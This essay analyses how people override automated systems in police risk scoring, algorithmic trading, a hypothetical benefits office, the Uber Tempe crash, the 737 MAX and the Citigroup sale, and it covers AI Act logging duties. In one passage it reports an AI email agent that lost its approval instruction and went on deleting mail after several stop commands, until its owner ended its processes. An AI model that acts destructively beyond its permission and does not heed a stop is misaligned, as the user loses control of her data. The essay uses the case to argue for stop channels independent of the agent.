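Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the software assigns a risk level that determines which protective measures the police must take. Between 2007 and January 2025 the police carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). This Interior Ministry instruction has governed the updated system, VioGén-2, since 30 June 2025.

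The software assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. The officer may then raise the level but not lower it. To raise it, she must rely on signs that the form's indicators do not reflect, and she must consider the change necessary to protect the woman better. At later reassessments she may also rely on professional observations and on information from other institutions.

Limiting the grounds to facts the form leaves out keeps an officer from counting the same fact twice. If the software has already counted a knife, she should not raise the risk level because of it. But the formula may give the knife too little weight, and on a strict reading she would then have no ground for correcting it. Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, describes the grounds under the 2019 rules more broadly, as covering information that the indicators had not weighed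 adequately.

Morondo Taramundi explains that the 2019 rules, which predate VioGén-2, already required the officer to confirm the automatic risk level and allowed changes only upwards. One algorithm estimated the risk of repeated violence and another the risk of a lethal attack. If the lethal risk was high, the system raised the overall level by one step before the officer saw a result. When an officer raised it further, the courts received both the officer's assessment and the automatic one, and judges were free to disagree with both.

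There is a strong case here for letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it, because wrongly raising one would waste police time, while wrongly lowering one could take protection away from a woman in mortal danger. Women at higher levels received regular patrols past their homes, access to a shelter and police monitoring of the abuser's movements, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report.

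Police time is limited, however, and raising one woman's risk level can leave less of it for others. Suppose a unit can properly patrol the homes of 20 women. If the software rates 18 as high risk and officers raise another ten to that level as a precaution, the unit must spread its patrols over 28 homes. Officers cannot lower a level to free up a patrol, even if they are confident that one of the ten is safe.

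The instruction partly addresses this problem by separating the decision about risk from the control of resources. The measures for each level are compulsory. If they exceed what the officer can arrange, she must notify the people who can assign staff and equipment and record the problem in the system. If she has only a modest worry, she can also add protective measures without raising the level, which takes fewer resources.

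If an officer raises a risk level by mistake, the error need not last, because the software assigns a new level at each regular reassessment. After the first follow-up assessment, and if no new incident occurs, the police must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30 days. A low-risk case can wait 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 days if they are not.

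The same timetable means more work for the police when they raise a level. Over 90 days, a case that stays at high risk needs at least twelve reassessments, while one at medium needs three. An overworked officer who hesitates between the two has a reason to leave the software's rating unchanged, although under the rules she should err on the side of protection.

#### How often officers accepted the result

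Officers accepted the automatic risk level about 95 per cent of the time. The Star attributes this finding to the New York Times, and Morondo Taramundi also uses it. The figure is at least partly old, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes a 95 per cent figure to a 2014 study. All three sources describe the earlier system, so the figure does not measure how officers use VioGén-2.

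In a one-way system, an officer can raise a level she thinks is too low but must accept one she thinks is too high, so the statistics count some disagreement as acceptance. An acceptance rate of 95 per cent therefore means that officers raised the level in about one case in twenty. It does not show how often they would have lowered it.

Lobna Hemid's case shows that the power to raise a risk rating helps only if officers use it. After she reported her husband's violence in Madrid in 2022, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions and VioGén rated her risk as low. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the police accepted the rating and she went home. A ban on lowering the rating could not have helped her, because she needed an officer to raise it.

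A judgment of 30 September 2020 by the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, may show the opposite failure. According to Del Pozo Pérez (2023), in *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género*, the algorithm rated a woman's risk as low, and officers lowered the rating one level, to "not appreciated", without further enquiries. A judge relied on that assessment when refusing her a protection order, and her husband killed her a month later. If this account is right, the officers made the kind of change that a one-way rule forbids.

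Other descriptions of the judgment put the fault elsewhere. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, says the court ordered the ministry to pay compensation for a calculation error. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, treats the case as one of defective control of the risk assessment. Del Pozo Pérez herself also blames the data the officers entered. They left out the husband's criminal record for domestic violence, the presence of the children and the woman's allegation of sexual violence, among other things. She argues that a complete form would have produced a much higher rating.

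Her point about the data exposes a gap in any one-way override. The rule restricts how an officer may change the output, but the officer also supplies the input. An officer who marks "no" where the honest answer is "not known" may get a lower level without overriding anything. Under the 2025 instruction, officers can complete the initial form as often as necessary before they send the case to court, within a maximum of 72 hours. They have good reason to, since each new version can replace unknown answers with facts. But the police report includes only the final version, so a judge who reads it would not see whether an earlier version had produced a higher level.

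VioGén-2 has closed part of the gap. The Star reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that police must enter more information about her. About 85 per cent of the more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024 were in the lowest-risk categories, so a change at the bottom of the scale could affect many women. It may not bring them more frequent reviews, because the old rules required police to reassess an active case at the lowest level within 90 days, and the limit for a low-risk case without court measures is still 90 days. Any benefit to these women depends on the protective measures that now come with a low rating.

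### Releasing a blocked trade

One EU financial rule limits the power to override much more tightly, by scope, time and grounds. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, investment firms that trade by algorithm must automatically block or cancel orders that could take the firm past its own risk thresholds. To submit a blocked order anyway, a firm must have a procedure that applies to a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated individual must authorise it.

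Suppose a trading desk has an exposure limit of €10 million and already holds €9 million in one share. A client asks for a further €3 million, and the software blocks the order. The trader explains the request, risk management checks that the order is real and that the firm can bear €12 million, and the designated person authorises it. The desk's limit remains €10 million, so if the trader then types an order for €30 million instead of €3 million, the software still blocks it.

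If a firm had raised the desk's limit to €40 million to accommodate the client, the mistyped order would have gone through. Tying the release to one trade avoids this and keeps an exception from becoming the new rule unless someone decides it should.

The procedure's main drawback is delay. The price may move against the client while two people check the order, and a firm with only one designated person cannot release anything when that person is unreachable. The firm can appoint deputies, but a long list of them makes it easier for a trader to choose the most lenient. People can also disagree about what counts as "exceptional". A firm that releases twenty orders a day has probably set its thresholds too low, and should review them openly instead of calling each release an exception.

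VioGén and RTS 6 both make it easier to choose the safer course. A police officer can add protection on her own authority, and a trader can abandon an order without a release procedure. In each case the organisation had to decide beforehand which mistake was worse. That choice is less obvious for a benefits office, because a wrongful refusal harms a claimant, while a wrongful grant costs public money and may later leave the claimant in debt.

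### The European checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* presents several of these choices as questions. The European regulator wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, so ticking every box does not prove compliance with the law.

One item on the checklist is whether operators who can intervene in a system have a task description that explicitly includes the power to override. Adding this takes almost no effort and removes a common excuse. If a manager tells a caseworker that changing results is not her job, she can show him the document, though this will help less if he controls her bonus.

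The checklist also includes a formal "stop-the-line" right, which lets operators pause or halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. Suspicion is enough, because if operators had to prove the fault first, the office would keep sending out wrong decisions while they gathered evidence. Protection from reprisal matters more for a stop than for most overrides, because a caseworker who halts 460 claims on a false alarm will annoy the whole office.

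The checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds. Because these people may disagree, the organisation also needs an escalation procedure with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, a route to senior management. The checklist lets the organisation choose the tie-breaker, which could be a third caseworker, a manager or a standing rule that the claimant wins.

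The same procedure covers disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output. This could weaken the override, because a caseworker who has to escalate whenever the software reports 98 per cent confidence can only ask for those results to be changed. The cleaner's refusal might well be among them, since software that cannot determine the age of a payroll entry can treat an old wage as solid evidence. An office can avoid the problem by letting the caseworker's decision take effect while a senior colleague reviews the disagreement. Whose view should prevail when their ranks differ is a separate dispute.

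The EDPS also warns that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly is unfit for use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. Requiring sign-off or capping overrides can hide this need, because both reduce the number of overrides without improving the software. An office that limits overrides should also count the changes that caseworkers proposed but were not allowed to make.

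### A table of authority for the benefits office

The office could combine these devices as follows. The amounts are invented, and a richer or poorer office would choose others.

| Who decides | What they may change | Direction | Limit | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | A claim in the two-day queue | Refusal to grant | €1,200 a month, for three months | The claimant; the team leader, in a weekly list |
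| Two caseworkers, judging separately | A claim in the two-day queue | Grant to refusal | Any amount | The claimant, with reasons and how to appeal; the team leader |
| Team leader | A claim in the two-day queue | Refusal to grant | Above €1,200 a month, for three months | The claimant; the caseworker; the benefits manager |
| Team leader | A refusal already sent | In the claimant's favour | Back payment up to €5,000; the benefits manager decides above that | The claimant; the finance department |
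| Team leader and benefits manager together | A grant already paid | Against the claimant | Any amount | The claimant, before recovery begins; the finance department |
| Any caseworker or the analyst | The whole system | Stop only | Until the end of the next working day, unless the benefits manager extends it | All staff and the benefits manager, at once; the software supplier |
| Benefits manager, on the analyst's advice | The whole system, its rules and its thresholds | Restart or change | A review of every rule change after three months | All caseworkers; the software supplier |

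The cleaner is due €900 a month, so her caseworker can grant the claim alone. If she were due €1,500, the caseworker would need the team leader's approval, and the office would have to hold the claim if the team leader could not look at it within the two days. Otherwise, because of the cap, staff would be reversing the machine's decision three weeks later instead of overriding it in time.

When two caseworkers disagree about whether to replace a grant with a refusal, the grant stands. The office accepts that this rule will let some wrongful payments through, because a claimant without income can fall behind on rent within weeks, while the team leader can review a doubtful grant the following month.

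This arrangement takes much less time than having the team leader approve every change. Suppose that of 300 changes a month, 240 are grants below the cap, 30 are grants above it and 30 replace grants with refusals. The team leader spends ten minutes on each grant above the cap, or five hours in all. A second caseworker spends perhaps 20 minutes on each refusal, or ten hours in all. The total is 15 hours, compared with 50 if the team leader spent ten minutes on every change.

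Most of the saving comes from the 240 small grants that nobody checks in advance, which are also the table's weakest point. A caseworker could grant a friend's claim at €1,190 a month, and the office would pay €3,570 before the override expired. The team leader would have to spot the friend's grant among about 60 small grants on her weekly list.

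## Whether an override can take effect in time

An override works only if the overseer can finish it before the machine's decision does something that nobody can undo. She has to notice the output, understand what is wrong with it, decide what to do and act. These four steps together must take less time than she has:

*notice + understand + decide + act < time until the effect is irreversible*

The time an override takes is measured from when the system produces its output, so noticing includes any delay in telling the overseer. Acting includes the time the machinery takes to respond after she presses the button, such as the time a car takes to brake.

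Suppose the benefits software suspends a claimant's payments at 9 a.m. on Monday because of an old payroll entry, and the next payment file goes to the bank at 6 p.m. on Thursday. The office has 81 hours to reverse the suspension. A caseworker sees it on a daily list at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and phones the employer, who calls back at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. She restores the payment 15 minutes later, more than a day before the deadline. If the list came out only on Thursday mornings, the same 30-hour wait for the employer would take her past the deadline. She works on the case for perhaps half an hour, so an office with a weekly list would gain more from a daily one than from faster caseworkers.

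For a trade, the deadline depends on which mistake the software makes. If it wrongly blocks an order, the order waits, and the client loses only if the price moves. A client whose quote lasts 30 seconds will lose it if two people take three minutes to release the order, but can still trade at another price. If the software wrongly lets an order through, an exchange can match it in a fraction of a second, before anyone has read the screen.

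A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second, so its driver has seconds at most to intervene. The window must allow for slower responses as well as the average one. An operator who usually reacts in two seconds but takes four seconds one time in five will miss a three-second window on those slower occasions. The draft European standard's clause on reaction time will therefore be of little use if the times providers give are those of an alert person who knows a test is coming.

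### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video.

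| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, about 243 feet from the crash site | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Is still looking down |
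| 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Steers left |

The system used 5.4 of its 5.6 seconds before it alerted the operator. For the first 4.4 seconds, it repeatedly switched between classifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown. With each change it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was crossing the road. It then delayed braking for a second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began.

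The operator could still have acted without an alert. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to spot the pedestrian and start responding. It calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph and subtracted this from the time before impact. The estimate is a little cautious because braking also delays the car's arrival, giving the pedestrian more time to get clear.

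The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash.

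The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes could have made better use of the last two seconds, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that a standard Volvo either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

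An override that comes too late to prevent a crash may still save a life. If the operator had heard Volvo's warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.5 seconds later, and the brakes had reached full force at once, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 13 mph instead of 39. When braking within its limits could not prevent a collision, Uber's software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber later changed this rule, phased out the one-second suppression, kept Volvo's systems on and put a second operator back in the car.

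### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had minutes to respond, but software called MCAS kept undoing their corrections. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

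The pilots could stop or reverse each nose-down push by MCAS with switches on the control wheel. But according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered almost every push, but only partly countered the last few.

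A pair of cutout switches could end the cycle. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew encountered the same fault, used the switches and flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would deal with such a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), which describes the Indonesian investigators' final report. Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, which covers the same report. The delay alone did not cause the second flight to crash, since the first crew was just as slow and landed safely. But Boeing relied on a quick response when it rated the hazard "major", a class below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A higher rating would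 have led to a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design flaws.

The crews probably spent much of their time trying to understand the fault. The faulty sensor also made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but none of these other effects, so its test pilots had a much clearer problem than the crews did. The NTSB found that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots in either accident to begin the correct procedure immediately.

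The Ethiopian crew apparently used the cutout switches after MCAS had pushed the nose down twice. This stopped the software, but the aircraft remained out of balance from what MCAS had already done, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The switches also disconnected the electric controls the captain had been using to bring the nose back up. The flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the system back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the nose began to drop.

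Investigators disagreed over how much the crew could have done. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes March 2022 comments in which the NTSB said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event properly under existing procedures. After the Lion Air crash, regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for this kind of failure, but had not required formal training. The NTSB may be right that a crew who recognised the fault quickly would have had enough time, but a manufacturer still has to plan for an ordinary crew reading several alerts while pulling hard on the controls.

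### Citigroup's mistaken sale

An override can also be too easy. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker could have stopped a mistaken sale before it reached the market, but clicked past the warnings. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27.8 million over the failures behind the incident (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

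The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for value, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A missing data feed hid the mistake. One field on the screen should have shown the units multiplied by the index price, about $7,684, but without the feed the software multiplied them by −1. The trader checked only that field and saw −58,000,000, the expected figure.

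At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which traders could not override, and these stopped orders worth $248 billion. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them at once without reading the full list. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

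Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would take almost 24 minutes, so forcing traders to scroll through them would probably just have taught them to scroll quickly. A single prominent total would have been more useful, but the last box did show the total, and the trader still confirmed it. A hard limit on the whole basket therefore mattered more than a better pop-up. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled every order.

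The trading software limited the damage from the sale by spreading the orders over the day. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of the $189 billion that reached the software by the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10:30, almost 14 minutes after trading began. The trader had noticed a problem at 09:07, when a risk screen showed an unexpected position, and then needed several attempts to cancel. If sales ran at a steady pace, about $350 million of them took place in those three and a half minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the start.

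Other staff could have noticed sooner. The trading system issued 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The desk covering for that team did not escalate the alerts, and was phoning colleagues to find out why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team sent an email at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. The automatic controls were much more effective than the staff, and suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion.

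### A stop command needs its own channel

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, to sort her email. She knew what was going wrong and had decided what to do, but could not make her decision take effect. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. By her account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the agent lost her instruction.

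Screenshots show Yue asking at 6 p.m. what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, where she ended all its processes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the deletion as attempted and attributes the account to Yue. Nobody has published an independent investigation, and the screenshots do not show whether the agent read her messages too late or read them and carried on.

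In either case, she had to send the stop command through the same chat that had failed to preserve her earlier instruction. The command could work only if the agent received it, interpreted it correctly and acted on it. A stop with its own channel does not depend on the agent. It could end the program from outside or withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox, and it should work from a phone if the owner is likely to be away from the computer.

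A stop button inside a benefits office's claims software is useless if that software freezes. The office could instead give caseworkers a switch in the payment system that blocks new files from the claims software but lets existing payments continue. It should test the switch regularly and check what else the switch disconnects. The 737's cutout switches worked independently of MCAS, but they also cut off the electric controls that the Ethiopian crew needed.

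### Delays, holds, reversible steps and preset limits

The simplest way to give overseers more time is to delay the effect of a decision. The benefits office could write to a claimant before it suspends her payments and keep paying for another 14 days. Suppose the software proposes 100 suspensions a month, 20 of them wrong, and each claimant receives €900 a month. The office would pay about €33,600 to the 80 people who were no longer entitled to it, and might have to recover some of that later. But it would have two weeks to find the 20 mistakes before those claimants' payments stopped. It has no reason to delay approvals for as long, since a new claimant goes without the money while she waits.

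A delay helps only if someone uses it. If caseworkers do not open the files, the office makes the same errors two weeks later.

An automatic hold lets reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose 800 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims contain conflicting income records, and these include 300 of the software's 500 errors. Holding those 800 for a ten-minute review would take about 133 hours, or 8 per cent of the time needed to review every claim. The other 200 errors would still go through, because those claims contain no conflicting records to trigger a hold. The office also needs a rule for held claims that nobody reviews in time, such as a provisional payment after five days, so that a hold does not become a refusal the claimant is never told about.

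Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, which could have been used as a sign that the classification was unreliable. A rule that slowed the car whenever this happened might have given both the software and the operator more time. But a moving car cannot wait as a claim can, and slowing it carries its own risks. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unnecessary braking.

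Systems can also begin with a step that people can reverse. An email agent could move messages to a folder for 30 days before erasing them, giving its owner a month to object instead of a few minutes. A trading system could sell 1 per cent of a large order and pause until someone confirms the rest. For Citigroup's mistaken basket, that first sale would still have been almost $2 billion, more than the firm sold before the trader cancelled. The first step therefore needs a limit in money as well as a percentage.

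Where no person can react in time, people have to set limits beforehand. Volvo's automatic brakes work this way, and so does the $4 billion basket limit that Citigroup introduced in London eleven days after the incident. Such limits go out of date. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 5 per cent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, Citigroup raised that threshold to 15 per cent. It did not review the new figure until after the mistaken sale, more than two years later. The FCA concluded that the old threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

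A preset limit can also prevent the right action. Uber capped its software's braking at about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road, which is partly why the software would not brake hard in the Tempe emergency. At a bank, a $4 billion limit will block a genuine $5 billion sale as well as one entered by mistake. The bank therefore also needs a procedure for releasing blocked orders, such as the one in RTS 6.

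## What an override record contains

A caseworker who changes a refusal, or a bank that releases a blocked order, may have to explain the exception months later to someone who was not there. The override record should show that person what the machine produced, what the overseer saw and why she changed the result. A record for the cleaner's claim, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the cleaner's claim | Question it helps to answer later |
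|---|---|---|
| Original output | Refuse; income above the limit | What would have happened without the caseworker? |
| System version | Claims software 4.2, with the rules of 1 April 2026 | Which other claims went through the same rules? |
| Information shown | Wage of €1,450 a month; payroll entry dated March; no end date for the job | What could she have known? |
| Person and role | Caseworker 07; may grant up to €1,200 a month alone | Did she have the authority? |
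| Times | Output on Tuesday 14 April at 09:12; file opened on Wednesday at 10:05; decision at 10:41 | Did she act within the two working days? |
| New decision | Grant €900 a month for three months from 15 April | What did the payment system have to carry out? |
| Reason | Code: outdated payroll data. Note: "I phoned the hotel at 10:20. The manager confirmed that the job ended on 13 March." | What evidence did she have? |
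| People notified | Claimant, by letter, on 16 April; team leader, in the weekly list, on 17 April | Who had a chance to object? |
| Outcome | Added on 30 April: first payment sent. Added on 12 May: the employer's late report confirms 13 March. | Did the override take effect, and was it right? |

The software can fill in most of this by itself. The caseworker picks the code and types two sentences.

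A record should store the information shown at the time of the decision, because the data can change later. An office that assumes it can look the data up again could easily forget to do this. Once the hotel's late report arrives in May, the payroll record shows that the job ended on 13 March. A colleague who had let the refusal stand in April would then look careless, although his screen showed no end date. A record should also distinguish what the screen displayed from what the system held. Citigroup's trader could see only 18 of the 711 warnings without scrolling, so a log entry reading "711 warnings displayed" would have been misleading.

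Recording the system version lets the office find other people with the same problem. If the rules of 1 April treat an old wage as a current one, the office can search for every refusal under those rules and reverse the wrong ones. The caseworker's role needs its own entry because it can change. Caseworker 07 may be a team leader with much wider powers by the time of an audit, and the auditor needs to know what she could approve on 15 April.

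The opening and decision times are useful mainly for ruling things out. For example, a reviewer who decides four seconds after opening a ten-page file can't have read it in that time. The cleaner's file was open for 36 minutes, which is consistent with a phone call and some thought, but the reviewer could also have been on a break.

### Accepted outputs and failed attempts

If the office logs only successful overrides, the file will contain the same ordinary machine refusal in three different cases. In the first, nobody opened the claim. In the second, a caseworker opened it, checked the payroll date and agreed with the software. In the third, a caseworker tried to grant €1,500 a month, which is above her limit, and the refusal went out because the team leader never looked at her request.

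The office most urgently needs to know about the failed attempt, because an employee had found the mistake and the claimant still lost her money. An attempt can also fail because the caseworker clicks "grant" three minutes after the window closes, or because the payment program rejects the change. If the log recorded only successful overrides, managers would not see these failures and would have no reason to raise the limit, lengthen the window or repair the program.

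Failed stop commands belong in the log for the same reason. A log of when Summer Yue's email agent received each of her stop messages could have shown whether the agent was still working on an earlier step or had received the command and continued.

Software can log accepted outputs with almost no staff time. For example, it could record that a caseworker opened a refusal at 11:02, saw the payroll date and closed the file at 11:09 without a change. Anyone calculating an override rate also needs to count the accepted cases.

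### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after it reaches the market and the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list the events that serve these purposes. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, organisations must use the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose to determine which data are necessary.

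Article 12 does not mention overrides. A provider would still find it hard to justify leaving them out of the log, since 200 corrections a month for the same payroll fault are a clear sign of trouble. But the provider could log only that a caseworker changed "refuse" to "grant", because the article does not expressly require her reason, what she saw or any earlier attempt that failed.

The article is specific only about remote biometric identification, where the log must at least include:

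- when each use of the system started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result under the two-person rule in Article 14(5).

Only the last item identifies an overseer, and it does not expressly require a record of the overseer's decision. If one officer confirmed a match and the other rejected it, a log that gave both names but neither decision would satisfy the literal wording. A lawyer for someone the police wrongly stopped could not tell from that log whether both officers had agreed. The log must also include input data only for searches that produced a match, so it may be of little help in finding people the system missed.

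Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep a system's automatically generated logs, as far as they control them. They must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law is the most likely source of a different period. Article 19 sets a parallel duty for logs under the provider's control. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their financial-services documentation.

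Six months may be too short for a benefits office. If it deleted the cleaner's record in mid-October, it could not explain the override to an auditor in November. A regulator could cite the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" to ask for a longer period. The office could reasonably keep its records until the deadlines for appeals and for recovering money have passed.

The words "automatically generated" leave a larger gap. If staff correct results in a separate payment program, the AI system's log shows only that it refused the cleaner. The grant is recorded in the payment program and the note about the phone call may be in an email, and it is doubtful that Article 26(6) covers either. The office could keep every log that the article clearly covers and still be unable to explain the override.

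Other duties may fill part of the gap. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material must document each use in the police file and show that record to the authorities on request, but it too records use and need not describe a disagreement. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers in general against offering an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state her authority, what triggers her intervention, whom she escalates to and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

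### Two draft standards on logging

Engineers are writing two standards that would give providers more detail about what to log. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that refers to it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international text supplies the technical foundation, while European standards of this kind connect it to the AI Act and create a "presumption of conformity". A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements until someone shows otherwise.

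Neither text was final when Smith wrote on 5 June 2026. Voting on the international draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and the text had since reached the final-draft stage. DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. The year in that number does not prove that ISO has published the standard.

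The international draft goes further than Article 12 in what triggers logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as triggers. Human oversight includes interventions by users or operators, so a caseworker who changed a refusal would create a log entry.

That entry's contents are less satisfactory. The fields in VDE's summary include error codes, severity, retry attempts, fallback mechanisms, escalation and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These are better suited to recording a program's crash than a caseworker's disagreement with a program that is working as designed. The summary lists no field for the caseworker's reason or for what her screen showed. But the draft does not impose a fixed format, and its annex includes a sample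 data structure that providers can adapt, so a provider could add both.

CEN-CENELEC sent its own draft to DIN and the other national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The draft has clauses on events that help a deployer monitor the system, storage and retention, protecting the logs, and the people who review biometric matches. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log, which would help an office whose caseworkers start overriding refusals for a reason nobody foresaw. The draft mainly addresses organisations that supply AI systems, so the benefits office would be wise to put the missing override fields in its contract.

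### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government asks about override logs directly. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems and publish the final results. The assessment has 65 questions on risks and 41 on measures to reduce them, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

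One published example is close to the benefits office's situation. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts old recalculations of employment insurance by whether the claimant's benefit is likely to rise, fall or stay the same. The department wants to close the cases where no change is likely and let officers concentrate on the others. It answered "yes" when asked whether people could override the system's decisions and whether it had a process to log overrides.

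According to the department's other answers, the audit trail identifies the system version behind each decision but does not show who an authorised decision-maker is. The department also reported no process for granting, monitoring and revoking access to the system, and no mechanism for capturing user feedback. An auditor could therefore find out which version had marked a claim "no change", but might not be able to establish whether the person who reopened it had the authority to do so.

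The log also misses any mistake that nobody notices. The department's own worst case is a claimant who is entitled to more money but whose recalculation the model classifies as "no change". Officers spot-check a random sample of claims classified this way and recalculate when a claimant enquires about her file, but a claimant who does not know she is owed money has little reason to enquire.

The scoring gives departments little incentive to improve their logs. Under the official guide, a department reduces its impact score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, and otherwise gets no reduction. Employment and Social Development Canada earned one point for answering "yes" on override logging, but its score stayed at 30, so the point made no difference.

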